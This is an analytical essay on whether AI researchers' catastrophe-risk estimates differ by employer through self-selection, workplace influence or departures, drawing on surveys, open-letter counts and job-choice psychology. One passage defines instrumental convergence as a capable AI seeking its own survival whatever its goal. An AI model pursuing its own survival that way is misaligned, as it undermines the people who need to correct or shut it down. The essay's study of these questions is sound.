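# Do AI researchers choose employers by their risk estimates, or fit the estimates to the employer?

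## Risk estimates differ between AI workplaces, and two explanations why

People who work on artificial intelligence disagree about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and their estimates differ partly by employer. In a small 2021 survey, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 80% on average, while respondents from OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, averaged about 21%. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, described a different contrast when he resigned in September 2026. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks well and race ahead anyway, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our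 lives"* (Nolan, 2026).

Such gaps may exist because people with different views chose different employers, or because people adopted their colleagues' views. Which explanation is right affects how an outsider should interpret a probability given by an employee of a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models). The employer had little influence on an estimate the employee already held when joining, but if the job changed the estimate, the outsider needs to know whether it was raised or lowered.

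A risk estimate, which people in the field often call p(doom), is the probability that a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe, permanent loss. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained that some people use p(doom) to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. If the staff of two organisations define "doom" differently, their average estimates will differ even where they expect the same future. The article also listed estimates from 10–25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to 99.99% for the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who produces such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

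### What the surveys measured

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran the 2021 survey in May of that year, sending two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. They came from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and two university research centres, and some had recently left OpenAI. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and how likely it was that this would happen because AI systems failed to do what the people deploying them intended. The 44 people who answered gave median estimates of 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, with means of about 30% and 40%.

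The averages for MIRI and OpenAI come from the second question. Respondents who named any employer other than MIRI, including OpenAI, averaged 28%. OpenAI's average was close to the rest of the field's, so the divide was between MIRI and everyone else, not between companies and nonprofits.

Only 27 respondents gave an affiliation, and only five of those worked at MIRI, so one person answering 40% instead of 90% would have lowered MIRI's average by ten points. Nobody reported working at DeepMind, and Bensinger did not poll Anthropic, which was then brand new. He warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied, and that his own job might have affected what they said. Many respondents called their numbers uncertain or unstable. One who had answered 50% to the second question added that a narrower reading of it would lower the figure to about 15%.

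Another survey from the same period, with 75 respondents, found a median estimate of only 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, even though it also counted catastrophes from deliberate misuse. One of its organisers thought the mix of employers explained part of the difference, since just one of the 43 respondents who named an affiliation worked at MIRI. The mix can't explain all of it, because Bensinger's median stays at 26% among respondents who named an employer other than MIRI. The form of the question may also have mattered. Respondents to the 75-person survey chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, whereas Bensinger simply asked for a probability.

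More recent figures for the field are not broken down by employer. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to have their answers published gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. Nolan notes that the typical machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts gave 5% to extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The questions were worded differently, but one would expect a gap of that size when one group consists of people who work on the risk for a living.

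Critics of the Summit survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, pointed them to memos by prominent proponents of those ideas, and then polled them. One organiser conceded that the guest list leaned toward those ideas, as one would expect of an event about existential risk, but doubted that the memos had changed many answers. The same two suspicions arise for any workplace, that people with certain views are more likely to be there and that being there changes their views.

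A newer comparison between employers counts signatures on an open letter. In July 2026 more than a thousand frontier lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Andrew Trask divided each company's number of signers by its headcount on LinkedIn, and the blogger thezvi published the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*: 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including its AI division DeepMind. However, a signature is weak evidence of how likely a person thinks a catastrophe is, and thezvi observed that the wording allowed people to sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks. The Google figure is especially rough because the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* includes people well outside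 DeepMind, among them a security officer at Google Cloud. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders also signed, which may have made signing easier for their employees.

The most careful recent comparison of AI company employees with other groups concerns economics and does not compare their estimates of extinction risk. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from AI company staff, academic economists, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong accuracy records, and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected US economic growth of 2.5% a year, and differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, which has the same title, combines 52 industry and policy experts into one group. On average they gave a 62%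 chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, and the economists gave 61%.

The study treats AI company employees as one group, so it cannot show whether Anthropic's staff differ from OpenAI's. It is evidence against the idea that working in the industry gives people an unusual view of AI in general. Employees could still have distinctive views about catastrophe while holding ordinary expectations about growth.

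Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, grouped 111 AI experts by the kind of work they did, again without naming employers. Respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57. Respondents who were more familiar with ideas from the safety literature tended to be more concerned. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the claim that a capable AI would seek certain things, such as its own survival, whatever its final goal. The better respondents knew the term, the less they tended to agree that the risks are overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23), equivalent to about 5% of the variation in answers.

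Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. The data are equally compatible with the reverse, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also randomly assigned respondents a short passage to read and found no clear effect on their beliefs. A few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for years in a profession, but the result doesn't support the view that exposure alone produces concern. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of whom came through a single fellowship in Cambridge.

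Among these surveys, then, only Bensinger's attaches an employer to a risk estimate, and his answers are more than five years old.

### Sorting and drift

Sorting means that people with different estimates choose different workplaces, so the difference exists before they arrive. Their choice can also depend on their theory of change, which is their account of how working in a given place would reduce the risk. Suppose two researchers both put the risk at 20%. One thinks safety research requires access to the most capable models and joins a frontier lab. The other thinks the labs are the source of the danger and joins a nonprofit that campaigns against them. When the estimate is a reason for the choice, as it is for both of them, the process is theory-of-change sorting. Sorting can also be a by-product of choices made for other reasons. Someone who considers the risk negligible may join a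 lab because the job is interesting and well paid, which lowers the lab's average estimate.

Many people inside the labs give the first kind of explanation. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote, in a comment on the statement that akrolsmir copied, that he had dedicated his career to AI safety because he believes highly capable AI can go very well or very badly. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI (the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend), joined the company's board and safety committee in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted his warning that humanity will permanently lose control of superintelligence if companies build it without more robust alignment. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he joined to reduce that risk. Joe Carlsmith, who left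 Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Even Coxon, a critic, says his former colleagues at Anthropic believe that no rival will act as responsibly as they will, so they have the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely.

The competing explanation is drift, in which people's estimates move toward the prevailing view at their workplace, whatever the cause. One possible cause is rationalization, in which people change their estimates because they want to see their jobs as justified, not because of evidence. Another is learning, in which they respond to evidence, including evidence that only insiders see. Colleagues may also converge simply because they talk every day.

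Critics of the labs usually favor an explanation close to rationalization. They argue against taking a job at one because the commercial pressure to keep advancing models distorts what employees think, say and work on. In their view, newcomers who hope to steer the company from within must first gain influence there, and by then the company is likely to have changed them. They cite Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI research scientist, as someone who noticed the distortion firsthand. They add that safety-minded people founded most of these companies, and that many of the founders have since left or given in to the pressure.

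The simplest version of this argument doesn't easily explain why some staff stay and speak openly about high risk. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks added that, in general, more senior employees are more concerned. If people talked themselves into calm to justify their jobs, one might expect the most senior, who have the most invested in the company, to be the calmest. But Marks was giving an impression. Senior staff may also be more concerned because they have seen more evidence, or because those who were already worried joined early. Employees could also rationalize their jobs by overrating how much good their company does, while keeping a high estimate of the danger.

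Drift can also push estimates up. A researcher at MIRI works among people who think the danger is extreme, and the organisation's purpose depends on that belief. Wanting to see their work as worthwhile would raise the researcher's estimate. Anyone who doubts the 2021 OpenAI average because of drift has the same reason to doubt the MIRI average.

### Why a single survey cannot decide

The difficulty is partly arithmetical. The average estimate at a workplace today equals the average that its present staff held when they arrived, plus the average change since then. For two workplaces, A and B, it follows that:

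gap today = (A's average on arrival − B's average on arrival) + (A's average change − B's average change)

Sorting produces a gap between workplaces in the estimates people arrive with, and drift produces a gap in how much those estimates change afterwards. A survey taken once measures only the total. In Bensinger's data from May 2021, the gap between MIRI and OpenAI was about 59 points. The MIRI respondents could have arrived at 80% and the OpenAI respondents at 21%, with no change since. The answers would have been identical if both groups had arrived at 50%, and MIRI's estimates had then risen by 30 points while OpenAI's fell by 29. The survey also covers only people who are still there, so the gap in arrival estimates can grow through selective exit, when people whose estimates do not fit a workplace leave it.

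Asking employees why they joined is of limited help, because both explanations can lead to the same answer. A researcher who says in 2026 that she took the job to reduce the risk may be remembering her reason or supplying one that suits the job she now has. People also may not state the estimates they hold. Some critics told Axios that lab employees' warnings are hype meant to raise valuations and invite favourable regulation. Coxon maintained the opposite, that executives and senior researchers privately express fears that they tone down in the press.

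Both processes can also occur in the same person. Someone may join a lab because they think the risk is high and have a plan to lower it, then become less worried over several years among colleagues who worry little. Telling the processes apart requires recording the same person's estimate at least twice, including once before they took the job.

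## What each explanation predicts

Sorting, drift and selective exit can all produce the same gap in risk estimates between two workplaces, but through different events. Telling them apart requires working out beforehand what evidence each would leave. This is hardest for theory-of-change sorting, because a high risk estimate can be a reason either to join a frontier lab or to avoid one.

### How an estimate can favour a workplace

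Consider a researcher who wants to lower the probability of a catastrophe by as much as she can. Let p be her risk estimate, r the share of the risk that she would remove by working in a particular place, and h the risk that her work there would add, for instance by helping a company build more capable models sooner. The value of the job, by her own lights, is then:

value = p × r − h

One person's effect is tiny, so millionths are a convenient unit. If p is 0.5 and r is 5, she removes five millionths of a 50% risk, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2.5 millionths before she subtracts h.

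Suppose, with invented numbers, that work outside the labs has r = 2 and h = 0, while work at a lab has r = 5 and h = 1. For someone with p = 0.5, the lab is worth 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5 and outside work is worth 1.0, so she picks the lab. A colleague is equally worried but thinks safety work at a lab achieves little, so his r for the lab is 1. For him the lab is worth −0.5 and outside work is worth 1.0, so he stays outside, even though both would report the same risk estimate in a survey.

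The estimate still matters in this example. With her values of r and h, the lab is the better choice when 5p − 1 > 2p, that is, when p is above one third. Someone with an estimate of 10% and the same r and h would stay outside, where the work is worth 0.2 instead of −0.5. Sorting would therefore fill the lab with the more worried people, the reverse of the gap between MIRI and OpenAI in Bensinger's survey.

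Theory-of-change sorting predicts Bensinger's gap only with a further assumption, such as that r at a lab falls as p rises. This is plausible, because a person who thinks alignment is extremely hard has reason both to expect catastrophe and to doubt that a lab's methods will prevent it. Someone who is almost certain of doom and thinks nobody can do anything about it would set r close to zero everywhere, and might leave the field.

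The estimate does not affect the choice between the lab and outside work if the added risk is proportional to p. The fixed h above is artificial, since speeding up a technology presumably does more damage if the technology is more dangerous. If instead h = p × k, the value of each option becomes p × (r − k). Because p multiplies the value of every option, it cannot change their order. With r = 5 and k = 2 at the lab, and no added risk outside, the lab is worth 3p and outside work 2p, so the lab is the better choice whether a person's estimate is 1% or 90%. The estimate could still affect whether a person works on AI risk or on something else.

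Lab staff should be more worried than outsiders, less worried, or equally worried, depending on which assumption one makes. Theory-of-change sorting predicts nothing about a survey until someone states r and h in advance. An employee who works out r and h only after accepting the job can always find values that justify it. A dated record is therefore much more useful if, besides a probability, it includes what the person expected the work to achieve and what they thought of the alternatives.

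Some people who write about AI risk give more weight to the other terms than to p. In the discussion of *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that the right thing to focus on is the chance of influencing the outcome for the better, not p(doom). *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that it matters little where between 1% and 99% the chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century lies, because even 1% would make AI the most important existential risk, since the chances from nuclear war and pandemics seem lower. That argument applies to choosing which risk to work on but doesn't carry over to choosing a workplace, where the same range may contain a threshold like the one at 33% in the first example.

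People also disagree about the real values of r and h. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a career-advice nonprofit, lists several things that would raise r at a lab. Safety researchers there may have stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators, and people who write safety policies have more access to the staff and systems their policies cover. But the guide also says the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies are likely to speed up progress toward very powerful AI, which leaves less time to reduce the risks.

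Both quantities depend on the job as well as the employer. According to the guide, building ever larger models probably speeds up the technology most, and adapting finished models to particular uses speeds it up less. Even alignment research can add to h. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, made models easier to control and has arguably sped up the whole field. The guide also says h could be smaller than it looks, because a slowdown now might lead to faster and more dangerous progress later, when much more computing power exists. Two careful people with the same p could easily disagree about whether a given job does net good.

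An observer could have inferred little about Carlsmith's move to Anthropic from his risk estimate alone. He put the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought Anthropic might play an important part in such an outcome. He tentatively judged the company to be good for the world on balance, but wrote that this was not decisive as long as his own work there would do good. In the formula, his r and h applied to a particular role, helping to design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude.

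### Three histories behind one survey result

A survey might find an average risk estimate of 15% at a lab and 40% at an organisation outside the labs. These numbers, and those in the histories that follow, are invented.

In the sorting history, people who joined the lab had an average risk estimate of 15% when they arrived, those who joined the outside organisation averaged 40%, and nobody has changed their estimate since.

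In the history where estimates drift to fit the employer, both groups' risk estimates averaged 28% on arrival. The average then fell by 13 points among the lab's staff and rose by 12 among the outside staff.

In the selective exit history, both groups also averaged 28% on arrival, and again nobody changed their estimate. Half of the lab's recruits put the risk at 15% and half at 41%, and everyone who said 41% has since left. Half of the outside organisation's recruits said 16% and half said 40%, and everyone who said 16% has left.

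An investigator who followed every recruit from the beginning would see the difference:

| Explanation | Gap on arrival, among everyone hired | Change within a person | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 25 points | None | People with high and low estimates, at equal rates |
| Drift | None | Down about 13 points at the lab, up about 12 outside | People with high and low arrival estimates, at equal rates |
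| Selective exit | None | None | The more worried leave the lab, and the less worried leave the outside organisation |

The investigator has to trace everyone hired, including those who have since left. If she looked up only what current staff wrote before they joined, she would find 15% for the lab and 40% for the outside organisation in both the sorting history and the selective exit history, because in the latter the people whose estimates would have closed the gap have left.

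Someone who spends months interviewing at a lab, meeting its staff and deciding whether to move may begin to change their mind about the risk before their first day of work. An estimate recorded before they applied is therefore better evidence of sorting than one from their first week. A lab that prefers applicants with moderate views would also produce a gap on arrival, even if the applicants gave no thought to the risk when choosing where to apply.

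Research on friendship has a similar timing problem. Cui (2026), in *Network Analysis in Communication Research*, compares two studies by Friemel, who asked whether school pupils influence each other's taste in media. One study followed 125 pupils in five newly formed classes. When its statistical model included only influence, four of the five estimates of influence were statistically significant. When the model also allowed for pupils choosing whom to talk to and for pupils naming the same programmes, none of the five was significant. The other study, of 336 pupils in established year groups, made similar allowances and still found influence.

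Cui does not treat the two results as contradictory, because the studies differed in several ways. In established groups, the pupils may have chosen their friends before observation began. A study of AI workplaces that begins with existing staff has the same problem, because it starts after most of the sorting is over.

### Changes that the workplace did not cause

Even a person's own before-and-after record can mislead, partly because people in different workplaces respond to the same events. If a new model alarms everyone and every estimate rises by ten points, the gap between the workplaces stays the same. An investigator who followed only the outside organisation might attribute the rise to its culture. She needs records from both workplaces over the same period, because changes in people's estimates explain the gap only to the extent that they differ between the two.

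Traits that nobody has measured create a harder problem. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) gives the example of a boy named Ian who jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him, or the two may have become friends through a love of roller coasters, which came from a taste for thrills that makes both of them likely to jump.

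They argue that Joey's past behaviour will predict Ian's future behaviour even if Joey has no influence on him. Joey's behaviour is evidence of his hidden taste for thrills. Because people with similar tastes become friends, Joey's taste is also evidence of Ian's, which affects what Ian does next. Adding Ian's past behaviour to the analysis does not remove the problem, because it reveals his taste only imperfectly.

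The same can happen with jobs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that some researchers at 28% have started to find the arguments for catastrophe less convincing. They become more willing to work at a lab, and over the next two years their estimates fall to 15%. The record looks the same as in the drift history, but some or all of the fall might have happened wherever they worked. Comparing them with similar researchers who turned down offers from the lab would help. If that group went from 28% to 20% over the same two years, only five of the thirteen points could be attributed to the lab. This comparison still assumes that the two groups were alike in every respect that matters, and Shalizi and Thomas stress that the data alone cannot confirm such an assumption.

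They also ran a simulation of the opposite error, mistaking copying for the effect of a lasting trait. Each simulated person had a fixed trait and an initial opinion set by a coin flip, so the two were unrelated at first. People with the same trait were more likely to be connected, and at each step one person almost always copied the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. After a while the trait predicted the opinion. In one run the association was significant in one direction, then reversed twice. If estimates spread through offices in this way, two organisations that began with the same mix of views could diverge, and chance would decide which ended up more worried.

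### How departures move an average

Selective exit is easy to overlook because it can shift a group's average belief without any member changing their mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky described it in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), an essay about why some cults seem to grow more fanatical after a prophecy fails. The usual explanation is that members who have given up a great deal for the belief cannot admit a mistake, so they believe harder. Yudkowsky proposed that the more sceptical members may simply leave first. He compared this to cooling a gas by letting the fastest atoms escape from a trap, which leaves the rest with a lower average energy.

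Yudkowsky's examples are anecdotes, but they show how exit can mix with other processes. On one mailing list about the future of technology, a few left-wing members insulted every libertarian. Most of the libertarians left, most of the others stopped posting, and the discussion moved substantially to the left. Those who stopped posting were still members, but anyone who judged opinion by reading the list would have thought they had left or changed their minds. Yudkowsky also thought that departures could change the minds of those who stay, because once the moderates have gone, the undecided hear only one side. In that case selective exit would cause drift, and the remaining staff's estimates should start to move only after the departures.

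Simple arithmetic limits how much selective exit can explain. If departures are the only thing that changes, then:

shift in the average = share who leave × (average of those who stay − average of those who leave)

In the invented history, the lab loses half its recruits, and the shift is 0.5 × (15 − 41) = −13 points. If only a tenth of the recruits had been at 41% and left, the shift would have been −2.6 points. A 25-point gap therefore requires either very high turnover or leavers whose views are far from the stayers'. An investigator can limit how much exit could explain without knowing every leaver's estimate. If a tenth of a lab's recruits have left, and she can rule out a difference of more than 40 points between stayers and leavers, exit has moved the lab's average by at most four points. Shalizi and Thomas suggest putting this kind of ceiling on what one process could produce by itself,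 so that anything above it is evidence for another.

Pay complicates the prediction about who leaves. 80,000 Hours uses "golden handcuffs" for pay so high, and so dependent on staying for several years, that some people don't leave as soon as they think they should. Lab staff whose views don't fit their employer may therefore stay for a long time, and the timing of their departure may depend more on the payment schedule than on any change in their beliefs. A nonprofit that pays less would lose such people sooner. If few worried lab staff leave, that is only weak evidence that they have come to accept the work.

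A departure over risk doesn't settle much by itself either. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) gives the danger that AI companies impose on society as a reason for leaving, but a person can leave for that reason after their p rises, after their r falls, or when a better job appears elsewhere.

Organisational psychologists study these processes under the name attraction-selection-attrition. Benjamin Schneider put the theory forward in the 1980s, and Jackson and Chung (2008) summarise it in *The People Make the Place Complicated*. In the theory, organisations attract people who resemble their members, hire similar people from among the applicants, and lose the ones who don't fit. The first two steps create a gap on arrival, and the last is selective exit.

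Schneider's theory is much more popular than its evidence justifies. In *Do the People Make the Place?*, Van Iddekinge, Harrison and colleagues (2025) found 321 studies that based their hypotheses on the theory, but only 77 of those tested any part of it. Only one published study directly tested the central claim that the cycle makes an organisation's members more alike. *Do People Make the Place?*, a different study with a nearly identical title, looked at the attraction step by offering people jobs at two organisations and asking them to accept one. People who chose one organisation differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but in none of the other needs measured. The theory is a good source of predictions, but the evidence for it is too limited to assume that sorting or exit explains most of a gap between AI workplaces.

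### Which came first, and whether the reasons were good

The tests so far can show that a belief came before a job, but not that the belief was well supported. A student may adopt a 40% risk estimate from friends in a campus group, never examine it, and then join a nonprofit because of it. This is a clear case of theory-of-change sorting, since the estimate led to the choice of job. But the estimate gives an outsider no more evidence about the risk than the friends' arguments do. Similarly, if fifty employees took their views from the same book before they applied, their estimates together are little better as evidence than one of them alone.

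People can also choose employers for reasons unrelated to the risk. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post by someone about to join a frontier lab's safety team, reviews what such work might achieve. A reader replied that the main reason to work at a lab is the higher pay and status. The author answered that the post had covered both under career advantages.

Pay could hide the effect of a researcher's estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher values a lab's higher salary as much as lowering the probability of catastrophe by one more millionth. With r = 5 and h = 1, the lab is now worth 5p − 1 + 1, or 5p, against 2p for outside work. The lab is then the better choice at every estimate above zero, instead of only those above one third. An investigator would find no relation between p and workplace, even though every researcher had considered p carefully.

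Researchers' views can also drift for good reasons. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, the author expected that working at a lab would probably change their views, perhaps too slowly to notice and in ways they might not currently approve of. As a first approximation, they expected a person's views to move toward the median of the people they talk to and the things they read. They saw this as mostly a drawback, but granted that their views could become more accurate if people at the lab understood the situation better. 80,000 Hours also notes that colleagues can change a newcomer's mind with good arguments as well as through social pressure.

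According to the post, a new employee at a large lab may spend little time with the company's median member. Someone on a safety team whose risk estimates average 35%, at a company that averages 15%, should drift toward 35% if daily contact is the cause. A study that compares each person only with the company's average would therefore miss some of the drift and might get its direction wrong. The financial incentive doesn't depend on the team, because everyone who holds the company's shares gains from its success.

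Telling whether a change of mind was learning or rationalization requires separate tests of what evidence the person saw and how they used it, because dates alone aren't enough.

### Combining weak tests

Each of these tests is weak, because each explanation can produce the other's pattern by accident or through some complication. Weak tests can still add up. The standard tool is the Bayes factor, which is the probability of a result if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. To update a belief, one multiplies:

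new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

This example uses invented probabilities and assumes that sorting and drift are the only candidates and equally likely at the start, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose dated records show that a lab's recruits already gave low estimates before they applied. If that result has a probability of 0.6 under sorting and 0.3 under drift, the Bayes factor is 2. Next, suppose that people who moved to a different workplace kept roughly the same estimate for two years afterwards. If the probability is 0.8 under sorting and 0.4 under drift, that gives another factor of 2. Finally, suppose that recent recruits and long-serving staff at the lab give similar average estimates. If the probability is 0.6 under sorting and 0.4 under drift, the factor is 1.5.

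None of these results would persuade a sceptic on its own. Starting from 50%, the first or second alone would raise the probability of sorting to 67%, and the third alone would raise it to 60%. If the results are independent, their combined factor is 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6, which raises the probability to 86%. One further result favouring drift by 3 to 1 would lower it to 67%.

Multiplying Bayes factors like this is valid only if knowing one result doesn't change how likely the others are under either explanation. Suppose the record of a researcher's early views consists of a blog post and an interview from the same month, in which he repeated what he had posted. The post has a Bayes factor of 2. Given the post, we would expect the interview under either explanation, so its factor is close to 1 and the total stays at about 2. Counting both at full value would give a total of 4 and put the probability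 of sorting at 80% instead of 67%.

In practice, the overlap between observations is often partial and harder to see. Ten colleagues who all became calmer after the same product launch are closer to one observation than to ten. A flaw shared by the sources matters just as much. If people are more likely to publish their early estimates when their later career is consistent with them, the dated records will be biased toward sorting, and collecting more of them will not remove the bias.

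The example also assumed that either sorting or drift explains the whole gap, which is unlikely. The 25 points could have built up in three stages, again with invented numbers. The lab's recruits average 23% and the outside organisation's 33%, a gap of 10 points on arrival. Departures then move the averages of those who remain to 20% and 36%, which adds 6 points. Their estimates then drift to averages of 15% and 40%, which adds another 9.

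Suppose an investigator finds that the arrival gap is 10 points. Pure sorting predicts 25 and pure drift predicts zero, so the result fits neither well. If its probability is 0.10 under sorting and 0.05 under drift, comparing only those two favours sorting by 2 to 1. But if its probability is 0.40 under the mixture, the result favours the mixture over sorting by 4 to 1 and over drift by 8 to 1. An investigator who did not consider the mixture would have reported support for sorting, even though sorting accounted for only 10 of the 25 points.

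## Estimates recorded before and after a job choice

To measure the gap on arrival, an investigator must know what people believed before the job could influence them. None of the surveys described so far followed AI researchers through a job change, so she must rely on whatever dated records exist, such as forecasts, blog posts, interviews and old questionnaires. Estimates recorded between a person's first thought of applying and their first day at work need particular care, because the prospect of the job can already have changed them.

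### The timing test

The test begins with an estimate recorded before the job offer, preferably before the person considered applying. The record should also make clear which outcome the person was estimating and by what date.

People's memories of their earlier estimates can't replace estimates recorded at the time. Wells and Iyengar (2005) found in *Positive Illusions of Preference Consistency* that graduating job seekers thought their preferences had been more consistent than their recorded answers showed. A researcher who recalls in 2026 the risk estimate she held in 2022 may make the same mistake and report that it hasn't changed when it has.

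The investigator next looks for a record from after the person accepted the job but before the first day at work. Comparing it with the earlier record shows whether the estimate changed while the person was deciding. News about AI can change everyone's estimates in the same months, so she collects the same pair of records for people who faced a similar choice and decided otherwise, such as researchers who turned down an offer from the same lab.

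People who turned down an offer are an imperfect comparison group, since they also have a decision to justify. Suppose, in a made-up example, that the average estimate of researchers who accept a lab's offer falls from 26% to 20% while they are deciding, and the average of those who decline rises from 31% to 34%. The gap between the two groups has grown by nine points. If the average for researchers who had no offer fell from 28% to 27% over the same months, then five of the nine points come from those who accepted, and four come from those who declined and became more worried than they would otherwise have been. Without the third group, the investigator might attribute all nine points to the lab's influence on those who accepted.

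In this example, five points of the final 14-point gap existed before anyone had an offer, which is evidence of sorting. The other nine points appeared during the decision.

### Beliefs that move before the decision

*Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, 2004) reports two experiments, each with 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, on how opinions change during a choice between jobs. In the first, students imagined they were about to graduate and were waiting for job offers in marketing. They rated how desirable certain job features were, such as a private office or a long commute, and how important the commute, office, vacation and salary were to them. After an unrelated task of five to ten minutes, they read about offers from two department store chains. Splendor offered a private office and an 18-minute commute,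 but little vacation and a salary $600 below the industry average of $40,000. Bonnie's Best offered $40,800 and more vacation, but a cubicle and a 40-minute commute.

The experimenters also placed one job in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area, and varied which job got the better location. When Splendor had the good location, 92% of students chose it, and when Bonnie's Best had it, 72% chose Bonnie's Best. When the students rated the features again, those who had picked Splendor favoured its features more strongly than before, and those who had picked Bonnie's Best shifted towards that job's features. Their ratings of how much each feature mattered also shifted to suit their choice, except for salary. A good location is no reason to care more about having a private office, so the students seem to have adjusted some of their reasons to fit the job they wanted.

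The second experiment tested whether such a shift happens only after a final decision. Leon Festinger, who developed the theory of cognitive dissonance, held that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict and may relieve it by changing the belief, but that this process starts only once they are committed. Simon and colleagues removed the difference in location and told students that another company might buy one of the two chains, which would eliminate its new jobs, so the students had to put off deciding. They rated the features while they waited, and only then said which way they were leaning. The experimenters then announced that there would be no takeover, and the students made their choice and rated everything again.

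The researchers combined the desirability ratings into a score that is positive when the ratings favour Splendor's features and negative when they favour those of Bonnie's Best. They left out four students whose final choice differed from their earlier leaning.

| Average score | Before the offers | While waiting | After choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who chose Splendor | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
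| Students who chose Bonnie's Best | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.27 |
| Gap | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The gap reflects both sorting and drift. It was 0.13 before the students had seen any offer, so those who later chose Bonnie's Best already cared more for the kind of thing it offered. It grew by 0.16 while they waited and by another 0.09 after they chose. An investigator whose earliest record came from the waiting period would find 0.29 of the final 0.38 already in place and attribute three quarters of the gap to sorting, although only a third existed before the offers.

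However, only the students who chose Bonnie's Best shifted reliably before they committed themselves. Those who chose Splendor barely shifted until afterwards.

Simon and colleagues explain the early shift by constraint satisfaction, a process in which considerations that fit together strengthen each other and weaken conflicting ones until the whole set favours one option. On this account, the shift is part of how people reach a decision. A researcher weighing an offer from a lab might likewise come to think more highly of its safety team, less highly of the alternatives, and see less danger before she makes up her mind.

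The students were choosing between imaginary jobs, and nobody asked them for a probability. Still, there is some reason to expect risk estimates to shift more than opinions about commuting, because arguments about AI risk are more abstract and ambiguous. Simon and colleagues had found bigger changes in earlier experiments on legal cases, and they thought one reason was that the legal arguments had these same qualities.

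Real job seekers also seem to settle on a job well before they accept it. Shumway's master's thesis, *A Longitudinal Expectancy Analysis of Occupational Choice* (1978), describes a study in which Sheridan, Richards and Slocum spoke to nursing graduates after every job interview over five months. Each time, they asked whether the nurse could name the job she would accept. Nearly all the nurses formally accepted a job they had chosen between one and 18 weeks earlier. What they valued in a job changed between the start of the search and this private choice, but not between the choice and the acceptance.

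Organisational researchers call such an early choice an implicit favourite, a term from Peer Soelberg's work in the 1960s. In the University of Florida's *Trying to choose which job you should take*, the researcher Brian Swider advises job seekers to look for information that contradicts their initial preference. He adds that knowing about the tendency reduces it only slightly.

Victor Vroom studied graduate students in industrial management in 1966 and found signs both that they chose employers to fit their goals and that the match changed afterwards. Shumway reports that the students named the three organisations they would most like to work for. They rated 15 goals by importance, and each organisation by how far it would help them reach those goals. Of the students, 59% chose the organisation that best matched their goals, or 76% when Vroom counted only organisations that had made an offer.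 The average match rose from 0.51 before the choice to 0.68 just after it, and in 1971 Vroom and Edward Deci reported that it had fallen to 0.38 after a year at work.

Edward Lawler and colleagues found a similar rise among applicants to accounting firms. On a scale from 1 (extremely desirable) to 9 (extremely undesirable), applicants rated the firms they later joined 2.6 before applying and 1.3 after choosing.

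Shumway attributes these rises to dissonance, but applicants also learn about an employer during interviews. Someone who liked their future colleagues, or got a better salary than expected, had a good reason to raise their rating.

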